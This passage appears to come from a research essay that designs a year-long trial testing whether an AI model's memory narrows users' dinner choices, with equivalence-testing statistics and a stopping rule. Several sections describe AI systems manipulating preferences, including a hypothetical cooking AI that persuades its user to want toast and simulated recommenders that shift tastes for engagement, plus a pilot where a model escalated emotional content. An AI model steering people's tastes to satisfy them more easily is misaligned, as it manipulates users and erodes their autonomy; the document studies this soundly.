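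Participants should agree in advance that their assistant may sometimes use an old or incomplete profile, without being told when. Every version of the profile must keep allergies, medical conditions and anything else that affects safety. Afterwards, researchers should tell each participant which version they had and offer to delete their data, as *Tailored to you* did. This offer may get little use. In the study by Jain and colleagues, only 6 of the 38 students deleted anything, 14 messages in all.

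Researchers should not use another person's real profile, even though it would make a striking contrast, because the assistant could reveal that person's private life to a stranger. Wang and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 100 for avoiding needless references to the user's profile, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 100 without a profile and 12 with one. Removing names wouldn't be enough to protect the other person's privacy. Replacing Ana's profile with a stranger's could also hide an allergy of hers from the assistant, and the two profiles would differ in so many ways that the result would be hard to interpret. A milder alternative is to withhold some of a person's own memories at random, as *Causal Memory Policy* proposes.

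### Offering wider options

If an assistant suggests only Thai and Italian food, Ana has little chance to show that she would choose Greek. A second test would therefore offer people more options and record what they choose. Each participant could choose ten dinners from 30 dishes shown in random order. An assistant using the participant's profile would suggest ten of the dishes, and one without the profile would suggest the other 20. Participants would not know which assistant suggested which dish. For participants whose assistant had never had memory, researchers would build a temporary profile from old conversations, with permission.

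Telling the usual assistant to give more varied answers wouldn't produce a wide enough list. *MemBubble* tested this kind of instruction and found that it had little effect. Rewording each request in ten ways helped more, but answers were still less varied with any of the five memory methods than without memory.

Someone choosing at random would take about three of the ten profile-based dishes. Suppose people whose assistant had no memory take five on average, and people whose assistant had memory all year take six. Most of the preference for familiar dishes would then have existed anyway, and a year with memory would have added one familiar dinner in ten. If both groups took five, memory would not have changed their tastes, and any narrowing in daily life would come from dishes the assistant didn't mention.

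The researchers then ask whether people endorse the range of their choices, including whether they would like more varied dinners and, if their tastes have changed this year, whether they are glad. These questions should come before participants see any summary of their choices. If Ana reads that she loves Thai food, she may agree partly because she has read it. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) cites an experiment in which researchers secretly altered the preferences people had just stated, and people often changed their views to match.

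### A better fit, or a taste the assistant created

If people whose assistants have memory choose from a smaller range and say they are happy with it, then arguably nothing has gone wrong. Perhaps Ana didn't enjoy two of the eight cuisines she cooked in January, and cooked them only because an assistant that knew nothing about her kept suggesting them. Dropping those two would leave her with six and improve her dinners. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), a study of AI agents that learn how a user likes to work, satisfaction kept rising from session to session when the agent had memory. Li and colleagues, who worry about gradual harm from AI, also accept that a change in a user isn't by itself evidence of harm, since people often seek advice in order to change.

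A user's satisfaction is hard to interpret because the assistant may have helped create the taste that it now satisfies. The forum post *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* describes a hypothetical cooking AI that learns it can easily persuade its user to order toast, and so never has to bake a cake again. That user might be perfectly satisfied, even though the AI steered them away from cake.

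*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated this problem with artificial users whose tastes gradually shifted toward what they expected to be recommended. One recommender was optimized for immediate engagement and another for long-term engagement. A third was optimized for long-term engagement but also rewarded for items that suited the users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The table shows the total value of the chosen items, judged by three sets of tastes.

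| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with credit for other tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender scored highest when judged by the tastes users had at the time, so it would have ranked first in a satisfaction survey, but it scored lowest by the other two standards. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which changing users' tastes would increase engagement, so their simulation shows that this can happen but not how often it does. A memory feature also need not be designed to increase engagement. However, the recommender that optimized only for the next choice also shifted tastes, though less.

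Neither alternative standard is fully convincing. Judging by original tastes treats every acquired taste as a loss. Random recommendations are a strange substitute for having no recommender. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) also object that some people welcome the change a recommender causes. They propose asking about meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, one of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. An assistant that made this happen would have changed a taste in the way the person wanted. But they concede that a system could also change people's meta-preferences and then satisfy those.

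*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight standards for how an AI should act when it can influence what people want. Each standard either might allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. A trial can't settle which standard is right, but it can collect better evidence than a satisfaction score. Researchers can ask people in January, before memory could have influenced them, whether they want their cooking to become more varied, and have them rate each cuisine then and again in December.

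Suppose Ana rates Thai and Greek food 8 out of 10 each in January, then rates Thai 9 and Greek 4 in December. By her December ratings, a month of only Thai food averages 9 and an even mix averages 6.5, so narrowing looks like a gain. By her January ratings, both average 8 and she gained nothing. The group without memory shows how much ratings drift over a year anyway, and it is a more realistic baseline than random recommendations because its members use a real assistant. If ratings of unfamiliar food fall further in the memory group, and people in that group had said in January that they wanted more variety, it becomes hard to defend the argument that narrower choices fit users better. If they had asked for fewer, more reliable dinners, that argument becomes much stronger.

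### Why a nonsignificant result is not enough

If a trial finds no significant difference, a company can't conclude that memory doesn't narrow choices, because a small or noisy study can easily miss a real effect. Drawing that kind of conclusion is a common mistake. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the conclusion rested on a nonsignificant result.

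*MemUse* found no significant effect of its memory conditions on satisfaction among 29 users, but the sample is too small to support its description of the effects as negligible. By Lakens's formula, comparing two conditions within the same 29 people can reliably rule out only effects of about 0.54 standard deviations or more.

A study cannot show that an effect is exactly zero, but it can show that the effect is too small to matter. In an equivalence test, researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one for each direction, to see whether the data rule out an effect that large. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives an easier way to apply the same test, which is to check that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between the smallest effects that would matter in each direction.

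The limits must be justified. For back pain measured on a 100-millimetre scale, *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a limit of 9 millimetres, the change at which patients say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal". A pilot for a memory study could show people pairs of monthly menus and find the smallest difference in entropy that most of them notice. That might be, for example, 0.08 nats, the difference between 6.5 and 6 effective options.

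Limits borrowed from elsewhere for what counts as a negligible effect could be far too generous. Drug regulators treat two versions of a medicine as equivalent if the 90 percent interval for the ratio of their measured levels lies between 0.80 and 1.25. If the same rule were applied to the effective number of options, a loss of almost one option in five could count as negligible. *Tailored to you* was designed to detect effects as small as 0.30 standard deviations, which would be 0.18 nats, or 16 percent fewer options, if entropy has a standard deviation of 0.6. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better guide use the smallest effect their sample can detect. With 100 people per group, that is about 0.41 standard deviations, or 22 percent fewer options on the same assumption, so researchers with a small sample could dismiss a large loss as unimportant.

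The next table uses limits of −0.08 and +0.08 and assumes that adjusting for baseline scores reduces the standard deviation to 0.43. Each group has 1,000 people, except in the last row, where each has 100.

| Estimated effect (nats) | 90% interval | Significant? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | −0.18 to −0.12 | Yes | Important narrowing |
| −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.03 | Yes | Narrowing, possibly important |
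| −0.04 | −0.07 to −0.01 | Yes | Narrowing too small to matter |
| −0.01 | −0.04 to +0.02 | No | No important effect |
| −0.05 (small study) | −0.15 to +0.05 | No | Undecided |

The last two results are not statistically significant, but only the first of the two is evidence against important narrowing. The third row shows the opposite problem, where a large trial detects an effect too small for anyone to notice. Ruling out an effect takes slightly more people than detecting one of the same size, because the multiplier in the earlier sample-size formula rises from 2.8 to 2.9. With these figures, about 490 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of ruling out an effect of 0.08 nats if memory had no effect.

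### One study from start to finish

Outside researchers could run the following trial with their own assistant, built on a model version that stays fixed throughout. Before recruiting, they would publish the analysis plan and run a short pilot. In the two-day pilot for *Tailored to you*, which had 119 participants, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so the researchers changed its instructions for every group.

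Software randomly assigns people to one of three groups, whose assistants have memory for all twelve months, only the last three months, or not at all. Comparing the first two groups tests whether the effect grows with exposure. All three assistants have the same instructions to use any relevant information they have about the user.

| Time | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Month before memory | Plan 30 dinners with the assistant and 30 from a menu, rate cuisines, say how much variety they want |
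| Months 1 to 12 | Use the assistant freely, repeat the dinner tasks monthly, keep a food diary for one week each quarter |
| End of month 12 | Plan the 30 dinners with the assistant that provide the main result |
| First week afterwards | With memory off for everyone, list dinners from memory and plan 30 from the menu |
| Second week | Choose from the wider list and answer the questions about endorsement |
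| Third week | Twelve-month group only: plan dinners with one of four randomly assigned profile versions |

The primary metric is the difference in choice entropy across ten cuisines between the twelve-month group and the group without memory, measured in the assisted dinners at the end of month 12. This difference shows whether memory narrowed choices while people were using it. If it did, the researchers then test the menu choices people made with memory off to see whether the people themselves changed. The smallest effect that matters is 0.08 nats in both tests. The crossed test week described earlier would divide the effect more fully, but it would add another comparison to an already long schedule.

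Like the panel described earlier, the trial might have to recruit about 3,100 people per group to finish with 1,000. If one group had 3 percent more finishers than the other, the dropout bounds would add about 0.04 nats of uncertainty in each direction, which is half the smallest effect that matters. The researchers should therefore pay everyone to complete the final menu task, including people who stopped using the assistant months ago.

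An independent committee reviews the data after three, six and nine months. A smaller range isn't harmful in itself, so the stopping rule requires evidence that people are worse off. The committee ends the memory treatment if both of these conditions hold:

- The whole 99.9 percent interval for the effect lies below −0.16 nats, twice the smallest effect that matters. With 1,000 people per group, this takes an estimate of about −0.22, or 20 percent fewer effective options.
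- More people with memory than without it say that their diet has become more restricted than they want.

The interval is strict because repeated checks make an alarming result more likely to occur by chance. The researchers immediately switch off memory for anyone whose assistant uses it dangerously, such as by suggesting a food that conflicts with a stored allergy. If such cases recur, the committee can pause the trial. The committee doesn't stop the trial early just because the groups look similar, since an effect may take months to develop.

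The trial would provide evidence of no important effect if the 90 percent intervals for both the assisted dinners and the menu choices lay entirely between −0.08 and +0.08 nats, and still did after the researchers applied the dropout bounds. The memory group's assistant must also have matched its suggestions to people's stored tastes more often than the other assistant did by chance. Otherwise, the memory did not work, and a null result would not be evidence about whether memory narrows choices.

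The average change can be near zero even if some people's choices narrow and others' broaden, so the researchers should also compare the spread of individual changes between the groups. They should specify in advance the few subgroups they will examine, such as people who plan most of their dinners with the assistant, since Li and colleagues warn that poorly designed subgroup analyses produce unreliable findings. With 200 heavy users in each group, the 90 percent interval would extend about 0.07 nats on either side of the estimate, so the trial could rule out important narrowing among heavy users only if their estimated effect were almost exactly zero.
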